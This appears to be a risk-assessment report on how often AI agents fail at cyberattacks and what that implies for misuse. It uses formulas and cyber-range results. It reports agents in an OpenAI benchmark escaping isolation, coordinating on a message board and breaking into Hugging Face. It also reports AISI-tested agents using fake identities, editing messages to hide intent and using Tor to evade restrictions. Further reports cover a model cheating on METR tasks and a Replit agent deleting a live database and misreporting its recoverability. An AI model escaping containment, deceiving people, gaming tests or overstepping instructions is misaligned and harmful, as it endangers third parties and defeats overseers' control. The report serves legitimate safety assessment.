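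These failures look more like consistent gaps in skill than random mistakes, and the actor got around them by choosing victims whose systems could be attacked without the missing skill. Such a gap therefore protects only targets that can't be attacked without that skill. Retrying at a well-defended company would probably have achieved nothing, but this hardly mattered to an actor who wanted money from anyone.

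AWS does not say how many targets the actor tried, so its account can't be used to calculate a success rate per target. Some organisations owned several of the firewalls, so there were fewer than 600 separate victims. The actor also used AI mainly as an adviser and programmer, which makes the case weaker evidence about agents that carry out whole attacks. But it does show that more than a month of failures at hardened targets did not stop the campaign. Amazon learned so much about the campaign because the actor had left plans, passwords and victims' data on an openly accessible server, a mistake unrelated to the failed attacks.

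The many-target calculation applies to a criminal who would be satisfied with any of a thousand companies, because the attack only has to work on the weakest one, but not to a spy who needs one ministry's files.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off its usual cyber safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. With no person directing them, they got out through a service that supplied them with software packages and attacked Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test.

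The intrusion left an unusually complete record of failures. Hugging Face's investigation recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has published a count of the failures, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face said most of the actions failed and "went nowhere".

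Those failures delayed the agents only briefly. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and ran their own commands there later that day. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. By the end they had run code on 41 production workers (the machines or processes that handle users' datasets), taken passwords and keys for several internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories.

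Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to sort security alerts, and it eventually connected the separate signals. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, after about two and a half days of activity inside its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the agents spread through its clusters over a weekend, and that the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

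The agents did less damage than their access allowed, partly because their goal was narrow. The only customer content they read was five datasets that appeared to be related to the benchmark, plus some operational records about search queries. Somebody who wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom would have had administrative access for more than a day.

Even a low chance of detection per failure would have ended this attack sooner. If "most" means at least 8,800 failed actions, and each had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the attack, the agents would have had about one chance in 6,700 of getting through that many. The true rate was probably much lower, although Hugging Face could not have seen all the failures, since some took place on an outside server that the agents used as a base. *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, from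 Constellation Research, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones. Failures can therefore alert defenders to an attack, but a large number of them can also make the successful steps harder to notice.

The agents were not especially careful to avoid notice. The security company HiddenLayer recovered 510 files that they had left in two public repositories over about eight and a half hours. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes an "extremely noisy" operation in which agents rebuilt the same tools several times, guessed file names that they could have looked up, and used one attack six times in six minutes with identical results. HiddenLayer found that most of what they tried failed, "but enough of it worked anyway". A human team could not have sustained so much wasted effort.

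### Alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI's own monitoring had detected the agents earlier. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym test in which agents were scanning the internal network and leaving messages for one another. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the package service. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. They let the tests resume on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out.

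The next alert that OpenAI acted on came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its systems, and concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected this attack to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that one of its teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access as early as late May, but that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know what these meant.

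OpenAI noticed the agents' behaviour at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face, but none of these detections stopped them for good. The failures were at the second and third factors above, understanding the alert and acting on it effectively. The response of 5 July closed one route, which would have been enough to stop an agent that knew no other.

Failures were also less final for the group than for its members. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, examined the records at OpenAI's offices and found that some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing the test, to learn something for the others. Some agents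 recruited others for this work, looking for those with little of their budget left.

In one such experiment, an agent would try to shut down the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether a modified, easier version would load in its place. If that didn't work, the agent could not get the original back, so its failure was final, but the rest of the group learned from it. The formula for W assumes that p stays the same from one run to the next. When agents can pass on what they learn from a failed run, p rises with each failure, and the formula underestimates the chance of eventual success.

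The agents' inability to solve the test as intended also didn't keep them out of trouble. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Some of these may be impossible. An assessor looking only at the benchmark would have recorded a systematic deficit on all 198, but the agents responded to that deficit by looking for another way to pass.

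Detection helps stop an attack only if defenders act before it finishes. Suppose they take an average of m hours to stop an intruder, with the same chance of doing so in every hour until they succeed. An attack that needs H hours then finishes first with probability e^(−H/m). With H = 13, the time the agents took to gain wide administrative access, and m = 60, about the time Hugging Face took, that probability is 81%. If the average response took six hours, it would be 11%. One incident can't establish either number, but the comparison shows how much protection a faster response can add even if defenders catch no more failures.

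### The AISI incident

People and monitoring did better in a smaller incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute compared two cyber ranges by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the range and acted against real people and organisations.

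AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one in five of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to pressure one of them, who refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, but noted that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that human vigilance had stopped them.

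The maintainer's refusal was final for that piece of code, but a persistent attacker could have tried another project. The maintainer did not need to know that an AI agent was involved, because open-source projects routinely review code from strangers. A step that depends on convincing a sceptical person is also hard for an attacker to rehearse.

The network alert came on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the first out-of-bounds action. An agent had triggered it by sending data through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

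The alert led AISI to one run, and a review of the records then revealed the others. The monitoring therefore caught one of the ten out-of-bounds runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for the detection rate, but they were not really independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind. AISI says that its monitoring was general-purpose and that a system designed to watch the evaluation could have raised the alarm sooner.

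### What carries over to a misuser

In both incidents, the agents chose the targets themselves to pass a test, and no one was misusing them. Their operators would have stopped them at once had they understood what was happening, whereas a misuser would keep an agent going.

The victims' responses are the part of these incidents that best applies to attacks directed by criminals. Hugging Face cut off access without knowing who was behind the attack, and the maintainer judged the code on its merits, so both would presumably have done the same in that case. The time Hugging Face took is therefore evidence of how quickly a technically strong company can stop a fast and noisy intruder, though other companies may be much slower, and Hugging Face should now be faster.

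AISI could end every run within an hour because it controlled the machines. A misuser who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has no such supervisor. If the misuser rents a model from an AI company, the company may fill that role, as Anthropic did when it detected the GTG-1002 campaign. An assessor should therefore estimate d separately for rented models and for models that a misuser can download.

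A human director could tell the agents to work more slowly and quietly, discard hopeless approaches and repair failed steps, which would reduce the number of visible mistakes. The director might also order the destructive commands that the agents at Hugging Face only simulated. However, OpenAI's attack involved hundreds of agents, driven mainly by a model that the company never meant to release, and few misusers could have assembled anything similar at the time.

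### Measuring how often defenders catch an agent

Assessors can learn little about d from most published success rates, because the tests usually have no defenders and cyber ranges often don't penalise alerts. The contests in *Cybersecurity AI* had live opponents, but scores for keeping services running don't measure how soon somebody would have noticed an intruder or whether detection would have ended the attempts.

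A more useful test would place the agent in a network monitored by people or automated systems that respond as they would in reality. For each failed run, the evaluator would record whether anyone noticed, how long that took, and whether the agent could have tried again. The defenders should not know when to expect an attack, because warned defenders will catch more than a company does on an ordinary weekend, and the measured value of d would be too high.

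A small test gives only a rough estimate of d. If 5 of 10 failed runs lead defenders to stop further attempts, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from 19% to 81%. For an agent that succeeds in 5% of runs, the chance of eventual success could be from 22%, at the low end of that interval, to 6%, at the high end. An assessor who relies on detection should use the low end for d, because overestimating d makes the harm look less likely than it is.

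An assessor without any such test can still use the formula backwards, by calculating the d that the safety claim would need, such as the 47% in the earlier example, and checking whether the defenders' record makes it believable. It may be believable for an attack on a single guarded facility where every attempt leads to an investigation, but it is not for a mass attack on small businesses that nobody monitors at night.

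### When the slip itself does the damage

Final failures protect people from a misuser because the agent's mistakes then hurt the person using it, but they hurt honest users too. If an agent with access to live data or money makes an irreversible mistake, the mistake itself does harm, even if nobody intended any.

If a run causes such an accident with probability r, the chance of at least one accident in N independent runs is

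1 − (1 − r)^N

| Accident rate per run (r) | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

This is the formula for pass@k with an accident in place of a success, so repeated runs make an accident more likely for an honest user, just as they make success more likely for a misuser. To keep the chance of an accident below 5% over 1,000 runs, r has to be below about 1 in 19,500. Confirming that by testing alone would take about 58,000 runs without an accident.

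In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with the software company Replit's coding agent. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

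Lemkin's loss was not final because the data could be restored, regardless of the agent's assessment. Backups, separate test systems and human approval before deletions all reduce irreversible accidents without making the agent more reliable. If 0.1% of runs accidentally delete data and 99% of those deletions are recoverable, only 0.001% of runs cause permanent loss. The chance of at least one permanent loss in 1,000 runs is then 1%, compared with 63% if no deletion were recoverable. Backups also limit what an intruder can destroy, which is probably why the actor in Amazon's report targeted backup servers.

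Better models do not automatically solve this problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton argued in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that a single success rate does not show whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes, fails predictably and keeps its errors from becoming severe. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Those models are no longer the newest, but the difference between how often an agent fails and how bad its failures are still matters to both kinds of user.

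An unreliable agent can therefore be useless to a misuser and still be dangerous. Suppose it destroys the system it is working on in 1% of runs. For someone trying to steal a secret from one computer without being noticed, this adds only slightly to d. But a company that uses the same agent for 100 maintenance jobs has a 63% chance of losing at least one system. Counting the agent's mistakes only as protection against the thief would leave out this larger risk.

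## Estimating how long a systematic deficit will protect

Retries do not remove a systematic deficit, but a new model, a larger budget or better software can. An assessor who finds that an agent has never completed a harmful task therefore still has to estimate the agent's *safety margin* and how fast it is shrinking. The safety margin is the gap between what the agent can do, with all the help a misuser could give it, and what the harm requires.

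### What counts as a safety margin

A record of failures shows a real safety margin only if four conditions hold:

1. The agent succeeds in almost none of many runs.
2. Each run has the largest budget that a misuser could afford.
3. The agent has good tools, including the software that manages its run.
4. No person available to the misuser can fill the gap.

The third condition is easy to overlook because evaluators often test a model with simple software of their own. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work) then closed the gap. Anyone relying on the first ranking would have blamed the other 17 models for a weakness that lay partly in their harnesses.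 Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) warns that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and treats the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy as a single system to assess.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber ranges provide a good public record of deficits that disappeared. The Last Ones, the 32-step range, simulates an attack on a small and weakly defended company network of about 20 machines, and the agent starts with access to the network. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens. The results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, and from a follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

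| Model | The Last Ones: average steps | The Last Ones: runs finished | Cooling Tower: runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6's zero successes met none of the four conditions, although an assessor could have read the result as protection before April. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. A full run cost only about $85, and models were still making progress when they reached the token limit. AISI used a simple harness, and nobody helped the agent past the steps where it got stuck.

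The rise from three finished runs to six is weak evidence of progress. Two identical agents with a 45% success rate, given ten runs each, would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The change on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that range before.

Cooling Tower also shows how easily an assessor can misidentify a deficit. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts of the range that involve ordinary office computing, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The protection ended with a later version of the same model. An assessor who had recorded the deficit as "cannot attack industrial control systems" would have expected the protection to last until a model learned to do so. AISI also noted that its estimates can change notably without a new model release.

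### How steady progress can look like a jump

A *capability jump* is a large rise in success at a task between one model and the next. Small improvements in a model's skills can produce one, because gains at each step multiply over a long task. The table shows this for a task of 32 equally difficult steps, in which a run ends at the first mistake. If q is the chance of success at each step, the average number of steps completed is q(1 − q^32)/(1 − q).

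| Success at each step | Mistakes per 100 steps | Average steps completed | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 2.3 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 10 | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 97% | 3 | 20 | 38% |
| 99% | 1 | 27 | 72% |

Mistakes become about three times rarer from each row to the next, but an evaluator who counted only completed tasks would see a completion rate of almost zero, then 3%, then 38%. The average number of steps rises earlier, so evaluators who track partial progress can get some warning before the completion rate climbs.

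The Last Ones fits this account fairly well. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which in the simple model corresponds to 95.3% success at each step and a 21% chance of finishing. It finished none of its ten runs, which would happen about 9% of the time at that rate. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which corresponds to 97.6% success at each step and a 46% chance of finishing, and its three completions are compatible with that. A reader who had done this calculation from the 16-step average would have expected some model to finish the range soon.

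The same average can also conceal a single step that the agent cannot do. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time at every step except the 17th, which it always fails. It completes 14.7 steps on average and never finishes. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time at every step has almost the same average, 15.3 steps, but finishes 19% of its runs. If the next model can do the 17th step as well as the others, the first agent's completion rate rises from zero to 72% at once. Until then, its average would have stayed at about 15 steps, however much it improved at the later steps.

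An evaluator can tell random slips from a single obstacle by looking at where runs end. Random slips spread the endings over the whole task, while a single obstacle makes many runs end at the same step. The evaluator can then give the agent a correct result at that step and let it continue, as in the test for human correction, to see how much performance will jump when a model overcomes the obstacle. The cause of the failure may still be unclear. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the record of steps alone isn't enough to tell whether models that stall partway through The Last Ones lack a cyber skill or can't plan over a long task.

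### Zero Energy

AISI's next published range, Zero Energy, was much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for agents to find. The agents received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network.

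*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The confidence bound for a row of failures also applies to a row of successes. After n successes in n runs, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/n), which is 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

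*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the runs were also cheap. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Once a model could solve the range, its successor soon solved it faster and for less money, an example of how reliability and cost tend to improve after a gain in reach.

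Several features of the test made success easier than it would be against a real company:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what a member of the public can do with the released models.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for an intruder and responding.
- A mistake in the network's configuration let the agents reach protected internal services from the start. They still had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an intruder who already has a foothold.
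- AISI had turned off some of Windows's built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation.

The third point limits the result most, because it leaves open whether the models could have broken in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately. But a misuser can often get a foothold by other means, such as a stolen password, and the result still applies in those cases.

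Other features may have made the range harder. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which left less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks a larger budget, a better harness or a person steering the agent could improve them. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures do not prove that there is a safety margin.

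The attacks faced no defenders, and what defenders could have done is now the most important unknown. It depends partly on how fast the attacks were. If defenders took an average of 60 hours to stop an intruder, then by the formula applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, a 42.6-hour attack would have a 49% chance of finishing before being stopped, and a 15.4-hour attack would have a 77% chance. If defenders took an average of six hours, the chances would be 0.1% and 8%.

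### Whether anything gave warning

Steady improvement at each step can't easily explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Suppose that Zero Energy had 32 equal steps and Sol's true success rate was 3.4%. To reach 78%, a model would have to make about one-thirteenth as many mistakes at each step. Even if Sol's true rate was 20%, a model would have to make about one-sixth as many. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If mistakes halve with each doubling, even the smaller improvement would take more than 12 months, but the two models came out only a few months apart.

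A new ability is a more likely explanation. Citing AISI's technical paper, Zorz reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen this behaviour in its ranges. If the range required such research and Sol could not do it, Sol's failures were systematic, and the next model no longer had that deficit.

Zero Energy was new, so there were no earlier results from which to learn this. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it on first use. The Next Web's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK's hardest AI hacking test* (2026) quotes a post by AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A range without a planted route also has no fixed list of steps, which would make partial attempts harder to score than on The Last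 Ones.

There was some warning elsewhere. In August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems
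- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone

AISI believes its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating, and they are most relevant to the second criterion. OpenAI's warning came more than three months before AISI published, but it relied on OpenAI's own tests of an unreleased model. An outside assessor who had only the public cyber range results would have had no comparable warning.

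Sometimes a deficit ends without any partial progress to observe. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes how the security company XBOW tested models on a component of the Chromium browser that isolates untrusted code. Earlier models had produced only false alarms, but Mythos Preview found real flaws. A count of correct findings would have stayed at zero across the earlier models and then risen without warning.

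The Last Ones gave useful warning because it had many steps and models had reached about half of them. An assessor should expect little warning where the harm depends on one discovery or where nobody has built a hard enough test.

### Doubling times and what followed

Trends offer another way to estimate how long a deficit will last. AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, as METR does for software, but uses the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. If a model's current horizon is H, the harm requires a horizon of R, and horizons double every D months, the time left is

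months left = D × log₂(R/H)

A model with a one-hour horizon needs four doublings to reach a harm that requires 16 hours. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which would have given 32 months of protection. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which gives 19 months. The expected protection fell by 13 months only because the estimated doubling time changed.

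Then AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would have brought that to about 40 minutes by April 2026. But Mythos Preview, announced that month, completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and those tasks would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at cyber tasks, which explains part of the difference, but the rest is still far too large for the trend to explain.

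AISI had not offered the trend as a prediction, and its account of the weaknesses is candid:

- Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured human times for them.
- For more than a third of all the tasks, AISI timed human experts. The other times are estimates.
- The trend depends on a small number of models, though leaving out any one of them moves the earlier doubling time only between 4.1 and 5.0 months.
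- The best models now succeed so often that the tasks can no longer show where their limits are.

AISI also found that METR's data on software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. This agreement makes the direction and rough speed of progress more credible, but it did not show how far the next two models would exceed the trend. AISI could not tell whether those models marked a faster trend or a single break from the old one. According to Thesis9, by December AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts that year and saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing.

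The token budget used in testing can affect the estimate as much as the trend does. AISI limited these runs to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, and acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. If a larger budget raised a model's horizon sevenfold, for example, that would equal 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month rate. An assessor who took H from the small-budget tests would then expect the protection to last about 13 months longer than it will.

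H has become harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs with cheating. Counting them as successes overstates what the model can do legitimately, but counting them as failures may understate it, since the model might have solved the task without cheating.

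For these reasons, the formula is more useful for checking optimism than for forecasting. If it gives only a few months even with the slower doubling time, the deficit offers little protection. A jump may end the protection much sooner than the formula predicts, even when it gives three years.

### A deficit that still held in September 2026

Some deficits have survived recent jumps in capability. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark contains 226 challenges, grouped by predicted difficulty, on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 86 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving 140 unsolved.

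| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In one case, the model found an unknown flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code. But Irregular had disabled the sandbox, which confines such code, and a complete attack on an ordinary browser would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

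The table is a poor guide to how long the zero on Elite challenges will last. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's results were almost the same on Easy, Medium and Hard, so the predicted difficulty is evidently a poor measure of how hard a challenge is for these models. If success had fallen steadily from Easy to Hard, the zero might have been a continuation of that decline, and an assessor could have watched the Hard results for warning. But the Elite challenges may require an ability that the others do not, in which case progress on the others will not show when a model is about to acquire it.

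Irregular's other tests point to a second possible deficit. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate in multi-stage operations was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and it succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios. Its average success rate at evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. A model that is much better at attacking but no better at hiding gains least against targets that respond quickly once they detect an attack. Because these figures are averages, they don't show whether the model fails at evasion randomly or always at the same challenges.

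There are already reasons to qualify the September finding. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold, and one way to meet it is to exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems. Zero Energy was also a hardened target in a sense, though a network is a different problem from a single well-protected product. The Elite result describes two models in September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An assessor should have the newer model tested on the same challenges before relying on the Elite result of zero.

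### The lag before open-weight models catch up

A deficit may end at different times for different misusers. It ends first for anyone who can use the best closed models, which companies run on their own computers and can monitor. It ends later for anyone who depends on open-weight models, which people can download, modify and run in private. The developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

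To measure the second delay, AISI compared open-weight models with older closed ones. The strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

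The lag was longer on the ranges, which resemble a whole attack more closely than the short tasks. For a harm that requires a long attack, an assessor should probably start from the seven months, although AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. The lag also varies between models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had itself been behind the best models.

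Open-weight models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 71 DeepSeek runs cost as much as one Opus run. The extra runs are a large advantage if failures are random, but they don't help if every run stalls at the same step. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled.

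If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which Irregular assessed in September 2026, open-weight models would match it between January and April 2027. That estimate is very uncertain. AISI warned that it can't predict from its measurements whether open-weight developers will reproduce the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, let alone later ones. A jump that depends on a new training method could take longer to copy, or much less time once the method is known.

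Until then, protection depends partly on the closed models' safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with agents' failures, we can't tell from the average whether the refusals are random or systematic. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. But OpenAI may restrict an account after repeated attempts, and it says that its models refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

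Cheap models are already good enough for less demanding attacks. In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. Illegal resale affects the estimate because it gives some misusers access to closed models without waiting for open-weight ones to catch up.

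### Whether biology tests would give warning

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two biology risk thresholds, for novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, for weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

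The cyber record partly supports this doubt. Sol's failures on Zero Energy were accurate results for Sol, but they did not show how close the next model would be. In biology, the most realistic tests also take months because they involve laboratory work. By the time Hong and colleagues published their trial of novices, newer models had overtaken the ones it tested. A step change could occur between the start of such a trial and its publication.

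However, slow physical work may also delay the harm. A model that suddenly became much better at designing an experiment would not give a novice the manual skill to carry it out, and many participants in that trial failed even with a workable plan. The Last Ones also shows that a test can give warning if it records partial progress. The disagreement is therefore about what keeps current models below the threshold. If they make occasional mistakes at many steps of a long process, rising scores on those steps should give some warning. But if they lack one kind of insight that a novel weapon would require, the scores may change little until a model has it.

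Before the next model arrives, evaluators can get some indication of how long a deficit will protect by giving the current model the missing insight in a harmless task of similar structure and measuring how much of the remaining work it completes. If it completes nearly all of it, the lack of that one insight is the only safety margin, and a test result below the threshold provides little evidence of how long that margin will last.

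## Combining the answers into a judgement with an expiry date

An assessor can combine the answers to the five questions in a fixed order, starting with whether any step is beyond both the agent and everyone available to the misuser. Such a step makes the chance of success zero, whatever the other answers are. If there is none, the assessor uses the success rate at each step, after human correction, to calculate the chance p that a run succeeds. Combining p with the share d of failed runs that are final gives the chance of eventual success against one target, and including the number of targets gives the chance of success against at least one. The price of a run comes last because it matters only if the misuser would run out of money first.

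The three cases below follow this order. All their inputs are illustrative, and none comes from measurements of a real attack.

### A search for flaws in copied software

In the first case, an agent looks for an exploitable flaw in a program that the misuser has installed on their own machine. Each run costs $10 and succeeds with probability 0.02. The misuser can reliably check each reported flaw by trying it on their own copy, and nobody else sees the failures. A success therefore costs $10/0.02, or $500, on average. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 150 runs, which cost about $1,500.

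This agent fails 49 times in 50, but its unreliability gives almost no protection. An evaluator who ran it 20 times could easily miss this, because there is a 67% chance that every run would fail. Even after 300 failures in a row, the evaluator could conclude only that a success probably costs at least $1,000.

If the failures were systematic instead, so that the agent always succeeded on one program in 50 and always failed on the others, a misuser who would accept a flaw in any program would still pay about $500 per success. The failures would probably stop only a misuser who needed a flaw in a particular program.

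### An intrusion into a monitored organisation

The second case is the 32-step task with a 90% chance of success at each step, carried out against an organisation that watches its network. The misuser has some skill and fixes a quarter of the failed steps, which raises the chance of a successful run from 3.4% to 8.3%. A run costs $100 and always starts at step one. Half of the failed runs end with the defenders shutting the misuser out for good. The chance of eventual success is

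0.083/(0.083 + 0.917 × 0.5) = 15%

The attempts end after fewer than two runs on average, at a cost of about $185, so money is not what limits this misuser.

If an attacker needs to succeed against only one of 20 such organisations, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 96%. That chance falls to 64% if one in ten lost targets leads to an arrest that ends the campaign, and to 26% if half of them do.

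The next table shows how the chance of success changes when one input at a time is halved or doubled. Each cell gives the chance against the single organisation, then against any of the 20.

| Input | Starting value | Change that helps the defenders | Change that helps the misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistakes per step | 10% | 20%: 1.1%, 20% | 5%: 45%, over 99.9% |
| Failures the misuser fixes | 25% | 12.5%: 10%, 88% | 50%: 32%, over 99.9% |
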